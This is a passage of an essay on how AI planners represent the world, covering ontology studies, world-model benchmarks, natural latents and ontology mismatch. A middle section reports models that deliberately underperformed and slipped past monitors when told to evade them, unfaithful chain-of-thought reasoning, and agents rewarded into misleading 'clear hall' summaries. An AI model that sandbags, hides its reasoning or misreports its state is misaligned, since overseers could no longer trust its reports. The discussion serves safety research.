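Languages also differ in which distinctions they require. Turkish speakers generally choose between past-tense endings according to whether they witnessed an event or inferred or heard about it. English speakers can add "apparently", but they don't have to. If the robot's summary is "the board is firm", it doesn't show whether the robot tested the board or somebody described it a year ago. A language model could record the source every time, but its training text contains a great deal of English that leaves the source out.

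### Fourteen questions for four chatbots

Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for assumptions of this kind in chatbots in *Ontologies in Design*. They use "ontology" more broadly than robot designers do, to mean what people allow themselves to think or talk about. They put 14 questions, once each, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Bard. Some were general, such as "What is an ontology?" and "What is a human?". Others asked what view of reality a person would form after memorising all the chatbot's training text, and which ontologies would reject the chatbot's definition of a human. At least two researchers analysed the answers independently before the team compared interpretations.

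All four chatbots treated a human as a biological individual. Bard's answer included the caveat that no single definition was universally accepted, but its definitions rested on the same assumption. Bard described people as interconnected beings only when the researchers told it to consider non-Western views.

When the researchers asked which philosophical positions a person could form from the training text, no chatbot mentioned a non-Western one. When they asked directly about non-Western positions, Bard named Taoism and the Māori concept of whakapapa. GPT-3.5 listed "African ontologies" as a single item, and GPT-4 did the same with all Indigenous ontologies. The chatbots seldom grouped Western schools of thought this way.

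Haghighi and colleagues conclude that the training data contained alternatives that were missing from the default answers, so adding more varied data might not be enough. This matters for a planner because its state will normally contain the default description. GPT-4o drew a tree as a lone trunk with no visible roots, and drew much the same tree when the request mentioned Iran. A planner that describes a forest as separate trunks will predict that felling one leaves the others unaffected. To the extent that neighbouring trees exchange nutrients through fungi on their roots, that prediction will be wrong, even though the language model could explain the exchange if asked.

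The same paper examines Generative Agents, a simulation in which a language model controls 25 characters. Each character has a store of memories in text, and the program retrieves those that score highest for recency, relevance and importance. The language model assigns the importance scores, and the developers' examples are a low score for eating breakfast and a high one for a breakup. Haghighi and colleagues ask who should decide what counts as important, since the scores help determine which memories a character can use when it plans. A loose floorboard might well score closer to breakfast than to a breakup. They also note that a user can set a character's stove on fire, but the program never updates the short description of who the character is. The planner's categories therefore come partly from the program around the language model.

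The study is limited as evidence about present systems because its chatbots are several generations old, and newer models may well answer differently. With only one answer to each question, it doesn't show how much a chatbot's answers vary. What a chatbot writes about its own assumptions is weak evidence about its internal workings, and none of the 14 questions involved choosing an action. Haghighi and colleagues present the exercise as a way to find assumptions, not as a representative test. It works well for that purpose, but it can't show how often a default description leads a planner to cause harm.

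### How well language models predict the next state

Li and colleagues tested predictions directly. A language model received the history of a text environment and the latest action, and had to write the environment's next response and whether the task had succeeded. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched exactly. The researchers tested seven existing models, first with instructions only and then with three examples as well. They also fine-tuned two small models on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded sequences of interaction for each environment except the software tools, for which they used 160,000 single exchanges. This is a selection of the results:

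| Model | Household tasks | Science tasks | Text adventures | Online shop | Software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35% | 13% | 9% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67% | 49% | 44% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9% | 99% | 71% | 79% | 49% |

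Exact matching gives no credit for a correct prediction worded differently. Giving GPT-5 three examples nearly doubled its score on household tasks, which suggests that many of its failures came from not knowing the expected format. For software tools, whose replies are very open-ended, Li and colleagues also measured the word overlap between predicted and actual replies. The fine-tuned model scored 79%, while the models without fine-tuning scored between 6% and 14%.

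The fine-tuned model got its near-perfect scores on the household and science tasks when it was given a full description of the starting state, including things hidden from the agent. A robot entering an unfamiliar flat has no such description, so the scores may not carry over. The game-playing agent in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* also had trouble with objects it hadn't yet seen.

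Li and colleagues then had seven agents choose whole sequences of actions inside the fine-tuned Qwen model and replayed those actions in the real environment. On household tasks, the agents succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 62% when they acted in the real environment from the start. In the online shop, their success rate fell from 30% to 20%, mainly because the shop's search results were so varied.

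These tests measure whether a model can predict the text that an environment produces. If that text never mentions the loose board, a prediction that omits it counts as a perfect match. High accuracy is good evidence that a model follows the consequences the text describes, but it doesn't show whether the model follows consequences the text omits.

Later work covers more realistic environments. The Qwen Team trained its model on more than 10 million recorded interaction sequences from settings that include web search, programming and command lines. The team reports that the model predicts better than existing frontier models, but it used its own benchmark, where scores depend on a written rubric and whoever writes the rubric decides which errors count. The model also accepts instructions to simulate particular conditions, such as a nearly full disk. Developers could use this feature to train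 agents on hazards that ordinary recordings seldom contain, if someone thinks to specify them.

General training on text doesn't guarantee this kind of skill. Zhu notes that a model trained to predict the next word may learn how actions change the world, since text describes many actions and their results. But a plausible continuation can still be wrong about what a particular action would do. For example, "The robot passed the vase and reached the kitchen" is a very plausible sentence whatever the condition of the floor, even though the floor could affect what happens.

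### In what sense a planner inherits human categories

A language-model planner inherits its vocabulary from people, along with habits such as the species bias described earlier. Whether it also inherits their categories depends on how the system uses the words when it chooses actions.

In the example of the loose board, the agent threw away the notes and kept only the summary, so the board couldn't affect its choice. Many agents also keep the tool's full reply in the prompt. The board might then lead the robot to take the long route even if the summary doesn't mention it. This protects the vase, but the summary no longer contains everything the planner considers. The summary is the planner's whole state only if the model has access to nothing else, and in that case anything the summary omits can't affect the plan.

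Training can also change how a model uses a word. Suppose a developer rewards the whole agent for fast deliveries, and the agent takes the short route whenever its summary describes the hall as "clear". Describing a hall as "clear" when there is a vase beside the path then earns more reward, so training makes the agent do it more often. The resident still reads "clear" in the ordinary sense, but the planner now uses it to mean that the robot can get through the hall quickly. The conditions for this are common. *WMLLM*, for example, jointly trains one model to predict outcomes and choose actions.

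Instructions can have a similar effect without any training, as when Claude Haiku 4.5's description of a pig changed with the briefing.

### Written reasoning and hidden computation

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as a remark that the user thought the answer was B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same mistake on similar prompts they tried. The first reply is weak, because agents read web pages and messages that contain other people's opinions.

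OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought, the text they write while they reason. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

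OpenAI notes that most of the findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The company found no evidence that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

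These results weaken the assumption that everything relevant to a plan will appear in the text. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on that assumption when they argued that people could easily detect a dangerous plan by reading it. However, the results concern reasoning about misbehaviour and don't show that models write false descriptions of hallways.

Changes in design could reduce the share of a language model's reasoning that appears in words. An ordinary language model passes its input through a stack of layers once for each word it produces. A looped model passes its internal state through some of the same layers several times before producing a word, so it can do more of its reasoning in vectors of numbers instead of words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra's use of this technique alarmed several safety experts.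 They mainly feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until people could no longer follow any of the steps, not that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorable reasoning, because other developers might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

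## Whether different learners arrive at the same categories

If planners come to do more of their reasoning in vectors of numbers, it will matter more whether those vectors capture the distinctions people make in words. Whether learners agree also matters for the argument about values, because if any competent learner would arrive at the same categories, a designer could defend them without appealing to anyone's interests, and the resident and the delivery firm would have less to argue about.

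### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, is the best-known version of the idea that different learners arrive at the same categories. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that rejects the hypothesis, summarises it as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are useful for prediction and that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on using them.

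The hypothesis includes three claims. The first is that a few numbers can summarize nearly everything about a detailed situation that affects what happens elsewhere or later. For example, a litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough for most predictions about what it will do to its surroundings. The second is that people, neural networks and other systems end up using the same summaries. The third is that ordinary human concepts such as "tree" are among those summaries.

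Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Air would have a temperature even if no learner represented it, and networks could all converge on categories that people have never thought of. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's research, also distinguishes the hypothesis from his mathematical account of what makes an abstraction natural. The mathematics could be correct even if real networks don't learn the abstractions it describes.

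### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the current form of that account. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that a learner can observe, and let $\Lambda$ be a variable in the learner's model. $\Lambda$ is a natural latent over the two parts if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{(mediation)}$$

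$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \qquad \text{(redundancy)}$$

Mediation means that someone who knows $\Lambda$ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about the positions of molecules in one region from those in the other.

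Suppose, for example, that a bag contains two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 70% of the time and one that lands heads 30% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it 1,000 times. Let $X_1$ be the first 500 results and $X_2$ the last 500. Given the coin's bias, the two halves are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. Either half also almost determines the bias, because a 70% coin has less than a one in a billion chance of landing heads 250 times or fewer in 500 flips. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent. With only five flips in each half, the bias would still mediate, but guessing the kind of coin from one half would be wrong about 16% of the time.

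A natural latent contains what the two parts have in common and nothing else. A learner could record the coin's bias together with the result of the first flip. That variable still mediates, but it contains too much to be natural, because nobody can recover the first flip from the last 500. A learner could instead record only "this is a coin from the bag". That variable is trivially recoverable from either half, but it doesn't explain why a run of heads in one half goes with a run of heads in the other.

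Many pairs of things have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be calculated with certainty from either one alone, and the two are independent once that quantity is known.

### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob have different models of the same world, with latent variables $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. They assign the same probabilities to what they might observe in two parts of that world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each one's latent variable mediates between those parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

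To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose that Bob's variable did not determine the value of Alice's. Anyone who knew Bob's variable could then calculate Alice's value from $X_1$ and so learn something new about $X_2$, because $X_2$ must give the same value. But Bob's variable mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, so once it is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$. Bob's variable must therefore determine the value of Alice's.

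Alice needs the redundancy condition to guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's. Bob could use the complete record of $X_1$ as his latent variable, since it mediates trivially, or the complete record of $X_2$. Alice's variable has to be a function of his in both cases, so she must be able to compute it from either part alone. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, and translation works in both directions.

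Real cases are rarely exact, so the theorem has an approximate form. It measures error as entropy $H$, the average uncertainty that remains about a variable, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and each part leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

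Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, for which either side could be the majority. The flips are independent given the bias, so $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero, and the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

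This translation works in only one direction. For example, the majority result of a series of coin flips is redundant but doesn't mediate. Over many flips, a 60% coin and a 90% coin both nearly always give a majority of heads, so a learner who recorded only the majority couldn't recover the bias.

### Measuring whether networks agree

The theorem doesn't prove that trained networks contain natural latents. Most of the evidence on whether these networks converge comes from comparing their internal states directly. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality.

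According to Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, their evidence came from 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each paired with a caption. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each image, the researchers found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption the ten others that the language model represented most similarly. They then counted how many of the ten matched. If $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in model $A$, the score for $n$ items is

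$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k^A(i) \cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

More capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, although the language models had learned from text alone. Huh and colleagues took this as a sign of convergence.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores can rise without any real increase in similarity. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall arrangement of all the items in two models. Its expected value is above zero even for two sets of random vectors, and it grows with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Larger models generally have vectors with more dimensions, and they also have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so for two models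 with 24 and 32 layers there are 768 chances to find a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, calculated the same score, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded and rescaled the original score $s$ so that anything at or below the threshold counts as zero:

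$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

For example, the correction changes a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 to 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models also agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that networks converge on neighbourhoods rather than on a complete map. They name this weaker hypothesis after Aristotle and describe it as a refinement of the original.

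*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the neighbour scores and the overall scores differ both in scale and in what they compare, so the results don't show which difference matters.

Koepke and colleagues doubt that the shared neighbourhoods are very precise. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may choose the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. If the collection contains only two cars, both models will probably match them with each other. In a larger collection, the vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

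They tested this by searching for neighbours among 15 million items. The overlap score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten to 0.08. That is still far above chance, but pairs that worked with the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. The agreement between vision and language remained stable only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is fairly coarse.

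Koepke and colleagues gave language models captions of up to 500 words for images in a large set of labelled photographs. Longer captions increased the agreement between language and vision models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, this agreement reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models. On a measure that ranks all the distances between items, it reached only 51–58%. The best recent language models did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued on tests closer to predicting the next word.

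Agreement on coarse categories is useful, since a planner that confused vases with dogs would be hard to work with. But many differences that matter for safety occur within a category. In almost any large collection, an intact vase and a cracked one are among the most similar items, as are a cat asleep under a car and a cat asleep beside it.

### Shared world or shared training

Two networks may agree because they have the same architecture or learned from overlapping collections of photographs and text that people chose to make and keep, rather than because of how the world is. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and finds that untrained models are more alike than trained ones, with a CKA score of 0.864 against 0.612. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared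 data. Vector length affects CKA, so the exact figures are hard to interpret, but the untrained models' score shows that models can score high without having learned about the world.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result for linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress data and then rebuild them. The training procedure determines whether the distances between items agree from one run to the next. What two models share therefore depends partly on an engineer's choices and partly on which kind of agreement a researcher tests.

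*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says there is "overwhelming" evidence that representations converge across architectures, kinds of data and even the human brain, but accepts that there is no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation, and suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task.

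In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models for planning in five simulated control tasks, using image encoders that had learned in different ways. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, SigLIP by matching images with text, and MAE by filling in missing parts of images. ResNet, an older design, uses a different kind of network from the other three. The encoders stayed fixed while each model learned to predict the next latent state from the current state and an action.

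During training, the models with SigLIP and MAE encoders came to share more neighbours with a reference model that used a small version of DINOv2. The overlap usually fell at first and then rose, so it was not just inherited from the encoders. The ResNet model stayed different throughout.

Models more similar to the reference did not always plan better, though. In a maze task, the models with larger DINOv2 encoders were among the most similar to the reference and succeeded in 72–74% of trials, while the ResNet model was the least similar and succeeded in 76%. The ResNet model did far worse on the other tasks, but the maze result suggests that a planner can do about as well with quite different internal states.

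Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one model to the last three of another, training only small networks to convert between them. If the two models represent the world in compatible ways, the combination should still be able to plan. Before being joined, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models both succeeded in every maze trial. In a second navigation task, which had a wall, the DINOv2 model succeeded in 90% of trials and the SigLIP model in 86%.

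| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

The maze results support the idea of a partly shared structure, since the converters were small. The wall results are mixed. Li and colleagues report a "retention" score, which divides the combined model's success rate by the product of the two original rates. For DINOv2 followed by SigLIP in the wall task, this gives $0.62 / (0.90 \times 0.86) = 0.80$, which can obscure the drop in success rate from at least 86% for each original model to 62% for the combined one. They attribute the failures of combinations that start with MAE to its weaker planning in that task, because a converter can't supply information that the first half never represented.

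All these models also used the same predictor design and training objective. The experiment therefore shows that different encoders can lead to similar world models when most other things are the same. It doesn't test whether a model trained on delivery times would resemble one trained on camera images.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, so it could not have picked up human categories from human data. Its training also didn't reward it for playing or representing positions as people do. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) nevertheless reports that researchers could accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts from the network's internal states. Many of these concepts became predictable at around the stage of training when the network's knowledge of openings was developing quickly.

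The overlap between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's is some of the best evidence that different learners find the same categories, since shared training data can't explain it. However, a concept that researchers can read from a network may play no part in its choice of moves. People and AlphaZero also share the rules of chess and the aim of winning, so their agreement could come from the structure of the game, the common aim, or both.

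Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They searched the network's latent states for simple directions that corresponded to plans (deliberate sequences of moves). They discarded any direction that contained nothing new compared with the states produced by human games, and kept only concepts that another AI system could learn and use.

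They then turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the opponent's king stands. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to its own first rank, to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves in such positions, all four grandmasters got better at finding the moves it would choose.

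Four players are a small sample, and the test measured their agreement with AlphaZero, not whether their results against opponents improved. Still, the result suggests that a capable learner can have both familiar and unfamiliar categories, and that people can learn some of the unfamiliar ones. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero often combines known ideas in ways that break with traditional chess principles because people have prior expectations about which ideas matter in a position. However, the people who learned these concepts were among the world's best players, and the resident of the flat might find a robot's unfamiliar categories much harder to understand.

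### Whether convergence would remove the value judgement

If learners did converge, designers would have less to decide. Ludwig's argument about scientific categories assumes there is more than one correct way to divide up the world. A defender of the hypothesis that learners converge could reply that there is only one sensible summary in the case of temperature, and that choosing it needs no judgement about what matters. This seems right, but it is less clear how many other categories are like temperature.

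*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that goals shape categories even when everything else is the same. In its example, a player moves a cursor around a grid of 36 black and white squares and flips their colours. Player A gets a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Player B gets a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the middle. Both have too little memory to treat every square separately. According to the essay, A should learn the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and B should learn "rim" and "middle".

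Suppose a board is white except for one black square in the top half. A gets 19 points whether that square is in a corner or in the middle. B gets 19 points if it is in a corner and 21 if it is in the middle. A summary that counts the colours in each half is the same for both boards, so it can't represent B's preference for the middle.

In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis agreed that a failure to converge across different goals would count against it, but argued that the hypothesis concerns systems with fairly general abilities and that a narrow system will use only some of the natural categories. The commenter added that a system could avoid all of them, for example by simulating every atom, but would need enormous resources to do so. The commenter also thought that different senses matter less as ability grows, since people can't see infrared light but have learned to use it.

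Another commenter put both players on the same board, which gives A a reason to learn about the rim and the middle in order to predict what B will do. Similarly, a robot that shares a flat with a person has a reason to notice which objects the person steps around. This reply is good but limited. It makes a category useful to the robot because someone values the thing, but the robot has less reason to represent something whose owner is away, or the distress of a mouse that never affects the robot's route.

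#### Several natural levels of detail

A natural latent is defined for two chosen parts of the world, and different parts give different latents. Either of two tissue samples from one Alabama sturgeon reveals that fish's genome. Either of two large catches from the lower Alabama River reveals how common each gene is in the local population, and either of two even larger catches, each from the whole range of the sturgeon and its relatives, reveals the same for the wider group. The individual, the local population and the wider group each provide a natural summary for one of these pairs.

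The theorem doesn't favour any of them, so it wouldn't settle the dispute over whether to count the sturgeon separately. Defenders can answer that there are only a few natural levels. The commenter who replied to the grid example expected a definite set of natural categories, not a continuous range. For example, a group made up of half the sturgeon and half the catfish in the river would be a poor summary of anything. Limiting the choice to natural categories rules out many bad ones, but the people on the river disagreed about which of the good ones to use.

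#### Agreement on predictions

Alice and Bob's guarantee also requires that they make the same predictions about the two parts. Let $X_1$ be a set of photographs of the flat taken tonight and $X_2$ a set taken tomorrow, and suppose nobody mends or replaces broken things overnight. If the vase is broken, both sets show it, so its condition is something they share. Any model that fully explains the connection between the two sets must include the vase's condition.

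A model trained only on delivery times doesn't have to explain that connection, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The result therefore gives designers a reason to train world models on broad prediction, but not a reason to assume that models trained in other ways have the same categories. Defenders such as Wentworth and Lorell present the theorem as a guarantee under stated conditions, and think it makes the wider convergence of minds plausible but doesn't prove it.

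#### Rare differences

Even approximate agreement can miss a variable completely if its value seldom changes. Suppose the vase is broken in one flat in a thousand. The entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $p$ is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which for $p = 0.001$ is about 0.011 bits. A model that contained no information about the vase would therefore leave an average of only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it. The bound in Wentworth and Lorell's coin example was 0.12 bits, about ten times as large. A translation guarantee of that size would hold for a planner that never represented breakage at all.

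The scores that compare networks are averages too. If 5 of 1,000 test images show a broken vase, two models could disagree about every neighbour of those five images and their score would fall by at most 0.005. A developer could fix this by testing images of broken vases separately or by requiring a much smaller error for the breakage variable, but would first have to decide that breakage deserved the extra attention.

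#### Natural categories that nobody values

A category can be natural without being important to anyone. The average size of the dust grains on a room's floor might be easy to estimate from either half of the room, and every capable learner might be able to represent it, but the resident would have no reason to care about it. Some things that people care about, such as whether a vase is an heirloom, are poor candidates for natural categories because the room may contain no evidence of them.

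The German foresters were choosing among categories that were all fairly natural. In a large forest, the two halves would give similar estimates of the timber per hectare, and also of the grazing. An officer could therefore have used Wentworth and Lorell's argument to defend both measurements as objective summaries of the forest. But with money for only one, the officer would still have had to choose between measuring timber, which brought the state revenue, and measuring grazing, which fed the villagers' cattle.

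Defenders would say this problem shrinks as systems become more capable, because a planner with enough memory can represent the timber, the grazing and the soil together. But people would still have to find the variable for grazing in the planner's model before they could give it any weight.

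## When a planner and its principals use different categories

A planner can pursue a goal only if someone can express it in terms of the planner's own states. The resident wants the vase to stay intact, but "vase" and "intact" are the resident's categories, and the robot's world model may use others. This difference is called an ontology mismatch. Resolving it requires a translation $g$ that maps each of the planner's states $z$ to a state the resident would recognise. The planner can then score $z$ as $U(g(z))$, where $U$ is the resident's objective.

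If the planner lacks the resident's distinction, as the position-only model does, no such translation exists. At best, $g$ could return a probability of breakage, which would be the same for every route that ends in the same state.

The planner may instead represent the distinction in another form. For example, its model might store the positions of thousands of points on the surfaces in the flat but have no variable for vases. The vase is intact as long as the distances between the points on it stay the same, so a fairly short program could work out the resident's category from the model, but somebody has to find that program.

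A planner can also draw finer distinctions than the resident does. This is often harmless. If a model records the vase's position to the millimetre, for example, the objective can give all the finer states the same score. It becomes a problem when the finer states divide one of the resident's concepts, such as "broken". If the model distinguishes a hairline crack, a chipped rim and a glued repair, the resident may never have decided which of these count as broken. Measuring the vase can't settle that, so somebody has to judge what matters about it.

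### When an agent replaces its own model

A mismatch can arise within a single agent if it learns a better model than the one its designer used to state its goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not refer to atoms. The agent cannot rank its plans until the goal is translated into the terms of the new model.

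A designer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about what an agent does to the world. Sensor readings are only a proxy for that, and the agent may find ways to manipulate them.

His own method works for models with a finite number of states. It looks for a mapping $\phi$ from the new model's states to the old one's, where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$. The utility of a new state is then an average of old utilities:

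$$U_{\text{new}}(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U_{\text{old}}(i)$$

The mapping should depend on how the states behave and not on their names. To find it, de Blanc adds a second mapping, here called $\psi$, from old states to new ones. Let $T^x$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states after action $x$, and $A$ the matrix of probabilities of each sensor reading, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The two mappings should satisfy

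$$\psi\,T_0^x\,\phi \approx T_1^x, \qquad \phi\,T_1^x\,\psi \approx T_0^x, \qquad A_0\phi \approx A_1, \qquad A_1\psi \approx A_0$$

Under the first condition, if the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The second condition is the same in reverse, and the other two require both models to predict similar sensor readings. A program starts from random mappings and adjusts them to reduce the total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

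De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle square about equally with the old second and third. The right end therefore has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, as most people would expect.

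This goal is easy to translate because a sensor identifies the right end. Suppose the goal had been the third square from the left. In the old corridor, that was also the square next to the right end, but in the new one they are different. The mapping gives a utility of 1 to the square next to the right end and about 0.5 to the third from the left, so the agent goes to the former. That is correct if the designer wanted the agent near a door on the right, and wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from a door on the left. The designer had no reason to specify which, because both descriptions once referred to the same square, and the agent can't infer it from the structure of the models.

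De Blanc comes close to this point when he considers whether the agent should stop one square short of the right end because the corridor is longer than expected. He treats that idea as far-fetched, which seems right, but rejecting it requires a judgement about the purpose of the goal.

The method also can't tell apart things that behave alike. Suppose both models have one state for the heirloom vase and another for a perfect copy, and nothing the robot can do or sense distinguishes them. Swapping the two in the mappings changes none of the predictions, so the score stays the same. A robot that used the swapped mappings would count replacing the heirloom with a copy as a success. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models, and offers it as a starting point for work on the subject.

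### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent starts with a written utility function, but people don't have one. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this makes translation harder than it looks.

People mostly care about things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world. People also care about the real values of these variables, not only their own estimates. A resident who wants the vase intact won't be satisfied with a convincing photograph of an intact vase.

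Some of the variables in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If ghosts don't exist, it isn't clear what would count as making them happy. He therefore calls it a "type error" to speak of a person's values being satisfied in the world outside their model. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

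An AI that tries to help a person may predict badly if it plans with the person's own model of the world, because it inherits that model's mistakes. But a more accurate model may not include the variables the person cares about.

Asking people for their preferences doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. They rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice killings that the pictures don't show. The AI may learn that people want atrocities kept out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they often can't foresee the results. They may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering. If the AI instead watches what people do, it can't learn how much they value the happiness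 of strangers whom their choices never affect.

The dilemma is much harder for ghosts than for trees. *The Pointers Problem* accepts that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, since examining one tells an observer about others. Natural latents are a later attempt to specify exactly when such a shared variable exists. Better science would not help the robot much with the ghost. If the resident asks it not to disturb the ghost in the hall, the robot could stay out of the hall at night to spare the resident's feelings, or treat the request as empty. Choosing between these responses requires a view about which of the resident's wishes deserve respect.

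### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a case where the planner's model contains the fact people want to know, but in an unfamiliar form. An AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes a camera's view of the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record. The planner searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

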